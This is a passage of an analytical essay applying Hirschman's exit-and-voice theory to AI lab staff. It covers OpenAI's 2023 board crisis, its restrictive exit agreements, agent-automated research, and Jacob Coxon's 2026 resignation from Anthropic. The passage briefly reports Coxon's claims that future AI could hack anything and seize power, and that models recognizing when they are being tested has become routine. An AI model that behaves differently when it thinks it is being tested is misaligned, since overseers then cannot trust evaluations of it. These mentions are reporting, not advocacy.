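The employees did not win on their own. Venture capital investors supported their demands, and Microsoft had a large investment to protect, though Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The investors' influence is difficult to separate from the employees' threat to leave, because the investors' shares would have been worth much less without the staff. One person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) predicted that OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was". Employees who owned shares had the same financial interest as the investors, in addition to any loyalty they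 felt to Altman.

The threat worked against directors who were trying to hold Altman, the chief executive, to account. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that they had been worried about his honesty and candor and "his resistance of board oversight". She had said in 2024 that he misled the board several times about the company's safety processes. Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". If Toner and Sutskever were right, the staff used their power to protect the person the board was supposed to supervise.

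The employees saw it differently, writing that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and they may have believed that a chaotic dismissal was itself dangerous. Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, decided that losing the company would be worse than keeping him. Still, employees can use the threat to leave for any purpose they share, including to push for a launch that safety staff oppose. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about governments, noting that people are as likely to praise a government for ignoring special interests as to criticize it for doing so. Most of the insiders who later described the Superalignment team's struggle for computing power said that it got worse after the board's defeat.

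### Who can threaten to leave

A single safety researcher can usually make a credible threat to leave but has little leverage. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, so he had somewhere to go, yet OpenAI's leaders had kept refusing his team's requests. A company can launch its next product without a team that studies how to control future systems, at least for a while. It depends more on safety staff if a law or its own published rules require their tests before a launch, although it may then be able to hire more compliant people to run the tests.

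A researcher who knows how to train large models ought to have more leverage, because losing that person can delay the next model and help a competitor build one. Some of these researchers favor slower development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But even eminent researchers have turned out to be replaceable. John Schulman, a co-founder who had been instrumental in launching ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. By then only three of the eleven founders were still at OpenAI, yet it has remained one of the leading developers. This evidence is lopsided, though, because outsiders hear about researchers who left but not about those who stayed because the leaders gave them what they wanted.

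Employees have far more power together than separately. Suppose a company would lose 2 points if any one of its ten training engineers left, because the other nine could cover the work, but 60 points if all ten left. If the company would lose 10 points by delaying a launch, it would refuse to delay when one engineer threatened to quit over it but agree when all ten did.

The difficult part of threatening to leave is acting together, which Clark and colleagues assume people have already managed. OpenAI's staff managed it in 2023 under unusually favorable conditions. Nearly all of them wanted one decision reversed, and they could all go to the same place with a leader they knew. Safety disputes tend to divide a workforce, since some employees think the company is reckless and others think it is too slow. Employees who object to the race among developers also can't credibly threaten to join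 a rival. They would have to be willing to leave the industry, which fewer people can afford to do. The signers of the July 2026 letter about slowing automated AI development would face this problem if they backed it with a threat to quit.

### Automated research and dependence on staff

The 2023 threat worked partly because OpenAI could not continue its research without its researchers. That may be changing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, the company's own AI agents are doing a growing share of its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

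| Research tasks given to agents | Earlier success rate without human help | Latest success rate without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run models for users | Not given | 25%, August to October |

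These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that agents do 46 percent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, in which case part of the rise comes from choosing more suitable tasks rather than from improvements in the agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It counted Claude as leading when it completed most of a task under human supervision.

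None of these figures measures bargaining power, so any effect on it has to be inferred. The most direct implication is that L falls. If agents can do much of a departing researcher's work, the company loses less when she goes and has less reason to give way. A mass walkout would also hurt the company less, because it would keep its agents and computers and could resume work with a smaller staff. The value of leaving might fall too, since rival developers with agents of their own would have less need to hire her. Both conditions for effective voice would then weaken.

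Clark and colleagues describe something similar in countries with large revenues from oil or minerals. A government that depends on taxes has to bargain with people who could move their money elsewhere, but it can ignore them if it gets its revenue from oil instead. In their model, this depends on oil's share of revenue, not the amount. The equivalent for an AI developer would be the share of essential work it can do without people who might quit, rather than the total work its agents do.

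That share may still be small. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind the company's recent GPT-6 Astra model. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. While that advantage lasts, automation could give the remaining researchers more leverage. On average, each OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of activity per day, so a company that loses someone who directs them well may lose more than one person's output. Safety work may also need more people for now. OpenAI's measure of staff effort on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and transfers after a security incident in July.

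If employees expect to lose leverage, they have a reason to ask for binding rights while they still have it. Clark and colleagues point out that when a ruler may soon need people less, the ruler's promises are believable only if institutions enforce them. They also note that oil did not undermine democracy in Norway or Canada, which had strong institutions before the money arrived. An employees' right of appeal to OpenAI's board, for example, would be easier to win while the company still needs most of its researchers, and more useful if the company could not withdraw it later.

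## The cost of leaving and of speaking afterwards

An employee who gives up on changing a company from inside can resign and then criticize it in public. The labor-market explanation assumes that AI researchers can afford to do both, but the costs are separate. When jobs are plentiful, researchers lose little income by leaving. That helps much less if a contract makes it expensive to criticize the company afterwards, as OpenAI's contracts did until May 2024.

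### What makes leaving cheap

The best evidence for the labor-market explanation is that criticizing the AI companies evidently did not end the careers of well-known dissenters. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the careers of the seven people who signed the June 2024 open letter by name. Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, also a nonprofit. Carroll Wainwright has a technical job at an organization he does not name, and Ramana Kumar leads an open-source software project.

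But these seven may have been willing to sign by name because they expected to find work. Two of the six anonymous signers had already left OpenAI, so they presumably feared some consequence other than dismissal.

Developers compete hard for researchers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large go to a few people who can build better models, but safety researchers also move easily between companies, as Leike and Coxon did. People who don't want to work for any developer can join nonprofits such as METR, which hired Tom Cunningham and Joe Benton, or Bengio's LawZero. Nonprofits usually pay much less, but they let a researcher stay in the field and publish.

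California law makes switching easier still. It voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which forbid a person to join a competitor for some time after leaving. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Since 2024 the law has also prohibited employers from trying to enforce non-compete clauses that employees signed in other states.

Many employees have also become rich before their companies went public. According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI completed a purchase of about $7 billion in shares from current and former staff, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Its employees had sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. Someone with a few million dollars in savings can take a job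 at a nonprofit salary or go without a salary.

### What makes leaving expensive

Shares can also discourage employees from leaving or from speaking out, depending on whether the employees own the shares yet and have been able to sell them.

| State of the shares | Effect on leaving | Effect on criticizing the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Promised but not vested | The employee loses them by leaving | None |
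| Vested but unsold | None, unless the company can cancel them | Criticism may reduce their value, and the company may control who can sell |
| Sold | Savings make it easier to go without a salary | None |

Technology companies typically promise shares that vest over about four years. The more the company succeeds, the more an employee loses by leaving early. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024, according to Vox, and $852 billion in the August 2026 share purchase. Suppose an employee was promised $1 million in shares in May 2024, vesting evenly over four years, and left after two. She would give up half of them, worth $500,000 at the time of the promise but about $5.3 million at the 2026 valuation, before allowing for new shares the company has issued since. A rival might replace $5.3 million, but a nonprofit almost certainly could not. The boom brings researchers generous offers,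 but it also raises the cost of leaving, especially for those who want to leave the industry.

Employees of a private company can turn vested shares into money mainly through tender offers, which are sales that the company organizes at a set price. Some prefer to wait. Anthropic's staff sold less in 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after a public offering, as 金融界 noted. An employee who is waiting to sell can normally resign and keep her vested shares, but she has a financial reason not to damage the company.

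Todor Markov spoke out although he had a financial reason not to. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic, and in April 2025 he and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Others with as much at stake may have stayed silent. This pressure should ease if OpenAI goes public, since former employees could then sell their shares without the company's help, usually after a waiting period. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现*.

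Employees on work visas may also lose their right to stay in the country. The H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers in the United States hold, depends on a sponsoring employer. A holder who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. That is long enough to join a rival that has already made an offer, but someone who wants to spend a year writing about the dangers of AI would usually have to change status or leave.

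Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, allows non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that six-month clauses were common at DeepMind and that some senior researchers had year-long clauses, during which Google paid them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had become a vice president at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to escape these terms. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Even a paid year away from AI work can leave a researcher badly out of date. But a clause against working for competitors should not stop anyone from joining a university or a campaign group.

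If ease of leaving explains public resignations, they should be rarer where leaving is harder. None of the thirteen well-known departures examined earlier was from DeepMind in Britain, which fits this prediction. But DeepMind differs from OpenAI in many other ways, and thirteen famous cases are a poor sample.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's treatment of departing employees is a better test because it changed the cost of speaking while their job prospects stayed much the same. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*.

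Departing OpenAI employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested shares, which the company called units. Someone who signs a release ordinarily gives up the right to sue over past events. OpenAI's agreement also banned employees from ever criticizing the company and from disclosing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars that they thought they had already earned.

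Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the threat to equity dated from 2019. Since at least 2017, the company had already been asking departing staff to accept a ban on criticizing it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post co-written by Adam Scholl. People who signed also accepted liability for any damages the company suffered if they broke the agreement, so a critical blog post could in theory have cost them more than they owned.

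OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly, and most gave in. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, OpenAI said it required a signature within the seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

When one former employee refused the first agreement and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned his shares, but he might have had no way to sell them for years. A company could make this threat and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

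Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose his equity, which made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth and which news outlets later estimated was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote on LessWrong on May 11 that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so refusing to sign did not free him to describe everything he had seen.

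The *Canaries* post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. Zvi, whom AIWI quoted, wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which was a slight exaggeration because a few other former employees had reported that they were not subject to it. Those who signed could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction with the company.

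### The company's reversal

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's story, according to AIWI. The next day, Altman wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made this hard to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day requirement. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the entity that handles employees' equity. These papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and choose who could sell shares in a tender offer. In a 2025 court declaration, Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, though executives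 do sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely. OpenAI did not directly address the accusation when Goldman asked for comment.

On May 22, 2024, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents. It also released former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had likewise agreed not to disparage them. It repeated that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so. If that is correct, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been prepared to give up, which made up most of his family's wealth.

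Some people received an email in which OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement, while others were released from only two of its provisions. Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR and used to work at OpenAI, pointed out in a comment on the *Canaries* post that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, so she could not tell whether the email had legal force. Another former employee noticed that OpenAI had withdrawn the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing the release would itself have been a breach. That person stayed quiet until the company gave permission.

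In a letter dated July 1, 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to the agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their complaint concerned what employees could tell regulators, which the SEC protects more strongly than public criticism. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing. They wanted a fine for each improper agreement, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

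OpenAI replied that it had changed its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). The reply did not address the allegation about compensation. In a letter to Altman on August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. The public still does not know whether the SEC took any action.

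### Anthropic's change and what remains in 2026

Anthropic had also used secret agreements, with a much weaker penalty. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity, so an employee who refused to sign could lose severance pay but not shares she already owned. McCandlish conceded that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms but would still honor its own obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

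By early 2026, companies still differed in whether they had made clear that their agreements cannot stop employees from raising safety concerns. AIWI reported the Future of Life Institute's scores on this point. Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for an explicit statement, and OpenAI and Google each got 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0 because they had published no such protection, though this does not prove that they use restrictive contracts.

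The companies' promises also did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold observed in 2025 that another frontier developer could still propose exit terms as broad as OpenAI's. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit could still keep that person quiet.

Confidentiality is probably the most important restriction that remains. As Barnes explained, a confidentiality agreement already forbids criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information. Without the clause, a former safety researcher can write that OpenAI is reckless, but she still cannot publish the test results that convinced her.

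Barnes also described pressures that don't depend on a contract. A company can be less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against her, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. These pressures matter especially to people who leave for research nonprofits, because studying the most capable models often requires the cooperation of the companies that build them. Someone who moves to a rival can more safely criticize her old employer, as Markov did, but may have to be more careful about criticizing the new one.

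### Both prices in the decision rule

The rule for choosing between exit and voice can include these costs. Let F be what an employee forfeits by leaving, such as unvested shares. It reduces the value of leaving from A to A − F, so she should stay and speak up rather than leave if

p > (A − F + c − D) / (R − D)

In the original example, A was 80, c was 5, D was 60 and R was 100. A forfeiture worth 10 points lowers the threshold from 0.625 to (80 − 10 + 5 − 60) / 40, or 0.375. Loyalty worth 10 points had the same effect.

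However, a loyal employee and one who is waiting for shares may behave differently while they stay. Hirschman expected loyal members to look for ways to fix the organization, but the prospect of losing shares gives an employee no reason to do so. She still prefers speaking up to silence only if p is above 0.125. If she thinks voice is hopeless and F is more than 20 points, she does best to stay and say nothing, because the new job is then worth less than 60 to her.

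A forfeiture can even discourage internal voice if dismissal also triggers it, as OpenAI's incorporation papers allowed. In the earlier example, speaking up carried a 25 percent chance of dismissal and was worth 63 points to the employee, while silence was worth 60. If she also lost vested shares worth 20 points when dismissed, speaking up would be worth only 58, and she would keep quiet.

OpenAI's exit agreement penalized departing employees only if they refused to sign it and promise silence. Suppose that voice has a 50 percent chance of working and that the freedom to criticize the company after leaving is worth 6 points to an employee. The table compares her choices with no exit agreement and with one that takes away vested shares worth 10 points to her if she refuses to sign.

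| Choice | No exit agreement | Agreement with a 10-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and speak up inside | 75 | 75 |
| Leave and say nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Leave and criticize the company | 86 | 76 |

She leaves in both cases, but under the agreement she leaves quietly. Severance pay worth 10 points, offered in return for silence, would also keep her from speaking, since leaving quietly would then be worth 90 points and leaving noisily 86. But the severance would make her richer, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away something she had earned.

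The numbers apply only if she knows about the agreement before she resigns. Many OpenAI employees did not know, because those who had signed could not warn them, so the agreement could not have been a reason for them to stay. They learned what they would lose by speaking only after they had resigned and taken the losses that came with leaving.

### Free to leave, but not to speak

Saunders's behavior before and after the reversal suggests how much the agreements mattered. He left without comment in February 2024. After the company promised to drop its ban on criticism, he signed the open letter, and in September he testified to the Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Demand for AI researchers probably did not change enough in those months to explain the difference. But other changes also made it easier to speak. Piper's reporting had made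 former employees' complaints widely known, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the letter's signers for free.

Barnes, by contrast, had signed the agreement but could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and she had sold all her OpenAI shares the year before. The agreements probably had the most effect on people who understood them and still had shares to lose.

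Before May 2024, most people who left OpenAI with equity could not criticize the company without risking that equity. The labor-market explanation is wrong about them if it means that demand for their skills let them afford to criticize OpenAI publicly. Kokotajlo spoke because he was willing to risk losing his equity, and most of his colleagues were not. Yet the episode supports the broader idea that cost affects who speaks, since some people who had been silent began criticizing OpenAI publicly soon after it removed the penalty.

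It also makes departures before and after May 2024 hard to compare. If more people have resigned publicly since then, the end of the ban may explain part of the increase, even if managers listened as much as before.

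## Public resignation as a way of speaking

Hirschman's definition of voice includes protests meant to mobilize public opinion, which people outside an organization can also join. This conflicts with his statement, taken literally, that a member who leaves loses the opportunity to use voice. For example, William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to the Senate seven months later. His testimony was voice by Hirschman's definition, even though he had already left.

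In his discussion of public evils, Hirschman argued that a person who leaves an organization still has a reason to want it to change if its harm will reach her anyway. She is therefore choosing between voice from within and voice from outside, and has to judge which would be more effective. If she leaves an AI developer, she can no longer object at a launch meeting or see the latest test results, but she can talk more freely to journalists and legislators, provided she has not signed away the right.

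Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice. Boycotters stop buying from a company, but they announce why and offer to come back if it changes. Researchers who resign publicly withhold their labor in much the same way, though few say what would bring them back.

### Resignation in protest

For their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior officials who left the American federal government between 1900 and 1970, and found that fewer than one in ten protested publicly when they left. British ministers did so much more often. Weisband and Franck explained the difference much as Thomson did. A minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament and can explain the decision there, while an American official loses his platform along with his job. Americans who protested also rarely held comparable office again. Weisband and Franck thought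 the public suffered from this silence, because the people who knew most about a bad policy said nothing while it could still be changed.

AI researchers today are in some ways closer to the British ministers. They can reach the public through social media, and several well-known critics have found good jobs afterwards. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put its staff closer to the American position.

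A resignation gives reporters an event to write about, which an internal memo usually does not. It also shows that the person was willing to give something up. But an employee can resign from a company only once, and afterward she has no say in its internal disputes.

### When departures set off protest

In his book Hirschman mostly expected easy exit to weaken voice, and for decades East Germany seemed to confirm this. Millions moved to the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Later the government expelled some of its most troublesome critics, which left fewer people to organize an opposition.

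In 1989 exit from East Germany, which had earlier weakened voice, began to strengthen it. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Protests then grew in Leipzig and other cities. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. In November the government opened the Wall.

Hirschman returned to the subject in a 1993 essay on the fate of East Germany, in which he argued that exit and voice had reinforced each other. People normally leave a country privately and for their own reasons, but so many East Germans left at once that their departures became a public event. The exodus alarmed loyal citizens who had no thought of leaving, and some of them finally decided to speak out.

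One researcher's resignation isn't a large enough loss of staff to cause alarm, but it can encourage colleagues to speak if it shows them that others share their view. The economist Timur Kuran explained the revolutions of 1989 partly this way. People hide opinions that seem dangerous to express, so nobody knows how common those opinions are until a few people state them openly.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

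Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, is the best-known recent departure that prompted colleagues to speak. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, whereas most earlier critics had worked on safety, policy or research into AI's effects.

He explained his decision in a series of posts on X, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprinted. His argument went roughly as follows:

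1. AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources.
2. The people building them sincerely believe that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives sound calmer in public than in private.
3. They continue because they are in a race. Anthropic's staff in particular think that nobody else will act responsibly.
4. Solving alignment in a hurry would be justified only by extraordinary confidence that there is no better path, and a private company should not make that gamble for everyone.
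5. A better path may exist. Recent security incidents had made agreements among American companies more feasible, though preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

In the last post he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". That makes his resignation more like a boycott than most, because it invites others to withhold their work until something changes.

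Coxon told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview that To Vima republished, that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its work on safety. That first departure looks like a customer changing brands, and there is no report that he protested publicly. He found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He then left the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

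He had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees there have to stay for six before any shares vest, so he left with none, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

All this fits the failed-voice explanation poorly. That explanation requires an objection that managers rejected, and no source reports one. Four months is also a short time to try to change a company. Above all, Anthropic's leaders did not need persuading about the danger. Coxon and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had both signed the July 2026 letter calling for a way to slow AI development. An employee who already agrees with the chief executive about the danger, and who thinks the company cannot remove it alone,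 has little to gain from raising it internally.

The explanation partly holds if the audience is the government rather than Anthropic's managers. The July letter was public voice addressed mainly to the US government, and two months later the United States still had no federal law on AI. Coxon may have concluded that this kind of voice had failed and that he needed a louder one. That would be a criticism of the government, but it would be little evidence of whether Anthropic's managers listen to their staff.

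The labor-market explanation does somewhat better, but Coxon was leaving the industry, so he was not relying on an offer from a rival. He could probably afford to leave because of his three years of work at two of the leading companies and his OpenAI shares. He also had less reason than a safety researcher to stay for the public's sake, since his work helped the company build more capable models.

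### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both still at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account within a day. In a qualification quoted by Common Dreams, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Nolan reported. Joe Benton, then on Anthropic's safety team, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Benton left for METR within weeks, so of the three, only Hubinger and Marks agreed and stayed.

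The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that these replies were the surprising part, since former employees had made similar claims before. Coxon had described what his colleagues believed, which outsiders could not check, and some of those colleagues then confirmed it under their own names.

This somewhat resembles Leipzig, where departures also prompted people who were staying to speak. But East Germans risked arrest by contradicting their government, while Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what their chief executive believed. Many employees had also already spoken publicly by signing the July letter. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, which shows that Anthropic will tolerate a frightening statement about AI from senior staff, but is weaker evidence that it would tolerate a statement accusing its leaders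 of breaking their own rules.

Anthropic did not immediately answer requests for comment (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). It later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. That answer addressed the quality of its safeguards, which Coxon had largely granted. His complaint was that earnest safety work was not enough under competitive pressure. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

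Amodei responded more directly, telling CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had come out a day earlier. paddo argued that the two agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also wanted the decision taken out of private hands, but under Amodei's plan Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

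### Costly signals

Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, which raises their valuations and invites regulation that favors the largest firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported this charge but called it reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models. Coxon answered the charge by pointing to the shares he had given up, telling Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

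Economists call such an act a costly signal. Anyone can say that a technology is dangerous, so the words alone don't distinguish people who believe it from people who want attention. An action distinguishes them if it requires a greater sacrifice than a pretender would make. Suppose the attention from a public resignation is worth 20 points to anyone, and giving the warning is worth another 40 to someone who believes it. The pretender would then sacrifice up to 20 points to resign publicly, and the believer up to 60.

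| Cost of resigning publicly | Pretender | Believer | What a resignation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Resigns | Resigns | Nothing about sincerity |
| 40 points | Stays | Resigns | The person is sincere |
| 70 points | Stays | Stays | Nobody resigns, so there is nothing to interpret |

OpenAI's old exit agreements may have put many sincerely worried people in the position described in the last row.

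Coxon's signal was fairly strong. He could have stayed another two months, collected his first shares in a company seeking a $2 trillion valuation, and then made the same protest. Leaving when he did suggests he thought the two months mattered, or that he was unwilling to keep doing the work. His OpenAI shares complicate this a little, because he could still gain from them if alarming statements do raise the value of AI companies. But he also accused OpenAI and suggested a possible ban on its main activity, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote its stock. Daniel Kokotajlo had sent a stronger signal in 2024 by risking most of his family's wealth.

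A costly signal shows that a person believes something, but a sincere belief can still be wrong. How much it should change an outsider's mind depends on how much more often such people form the belief when it is true than when it is false. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this decade at 10 percent and then learns that a particular researcher sincerely expects one. If researchers like this would reach that belief 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 47 percent. But if the belief is common in their social circle, they might reach it 60 percent of the time even when there is no danger, and the estimate should rise only to about 13 percent. Once the outsider is convinced that the belief is sincere, the amount of money the researcher gave up does not affect either estimate.

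Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, made a similar distinction without the arithmetic in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought that Coxon was well placed to report how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and that Hubinger had corroborated the report. But he saw less reason to trust such people about how the world works outside their technical field. He thought that to predict extinction, they need to explain how a superintelligent system with a hostile motive would kill everyone, including people who fight back, and he said Coxon had not tried.

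Marcus was not attacking Coxon personally, and defended him against people who spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, called him an entry-level employee, or portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

His criticism of the extinction claim is mostly fair, because Coxon asserted that AI could kill everyone without explaining how. But part of Coxon's testimony concerns his own field, pretraining research, which gave him direct evidence about how fast models are improving and how well their developers understand them. He told Mills, for example, that models recognizing when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work. An outsider can take such observations seriously and still doubt his forecast.

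### Hinton's departure and the reach of later warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. Lichtenberg reports that he did so specifically to speak freely about risk. Hinton told The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how his words affected Google, and he objected that the newspaper's article implied he had left to criticize the company. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

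By his own account, Hinton left because speaking as a Google employee would have been awkward for him and for the company, not because internal voice had failed. Miles Brundage later left OpenAI partly for a similar reason, to publish more freely. Hinton's reason for leaving is almost the reverse of Hirschman's statement that exit ends the opportunity for voice. It is less clear that Coxon resigned in order to speak freely, because Hubinger and Marks made comparably frightening statements without resigning.

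Hinton was far better known than Coxon and later won a Nobel Prize, but Coxon's warning spread much faster than earlier ones. Jan Leike's 2024 post about OpenAI's neglect of safety drew 6.1 million views, Lichtenberg found, and Mrinank Sharma's more general letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million within 48 hours. Coxon's first post passed 100 million within days and had reached 169 million by September 13, according to paddo. These figures count how often X displayed a post, so they overstate how many people saw it, and they cover different lengths of time, but the difference is still very large.

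One proposed reason is that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him, which made one person's claim more like a disclosure. paddo favored this view, borrowing the blogger Zvi's term "preference cascade" for the process Kuran saw in Eastern Europe. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views on the copy Marcus reproduced, about six times as many as Leike's resignation. So a statement by someone who stayed can reach more people than most resignations do, though this one was a reply to a resignation and might have attracted much less notice alone.

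Lichtenberg put more weight on politics. When Hinton left, ChatGPT was only a few months old and data centers were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centers quickly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. This may explain why the public was readier to hear bad news about AI companies. It explains the gap between Sharma and Coxon less well, because opinion was already turning against data centers when Sharma resigned, and people angry about their electricity bills do not necessarily worry about extinction.

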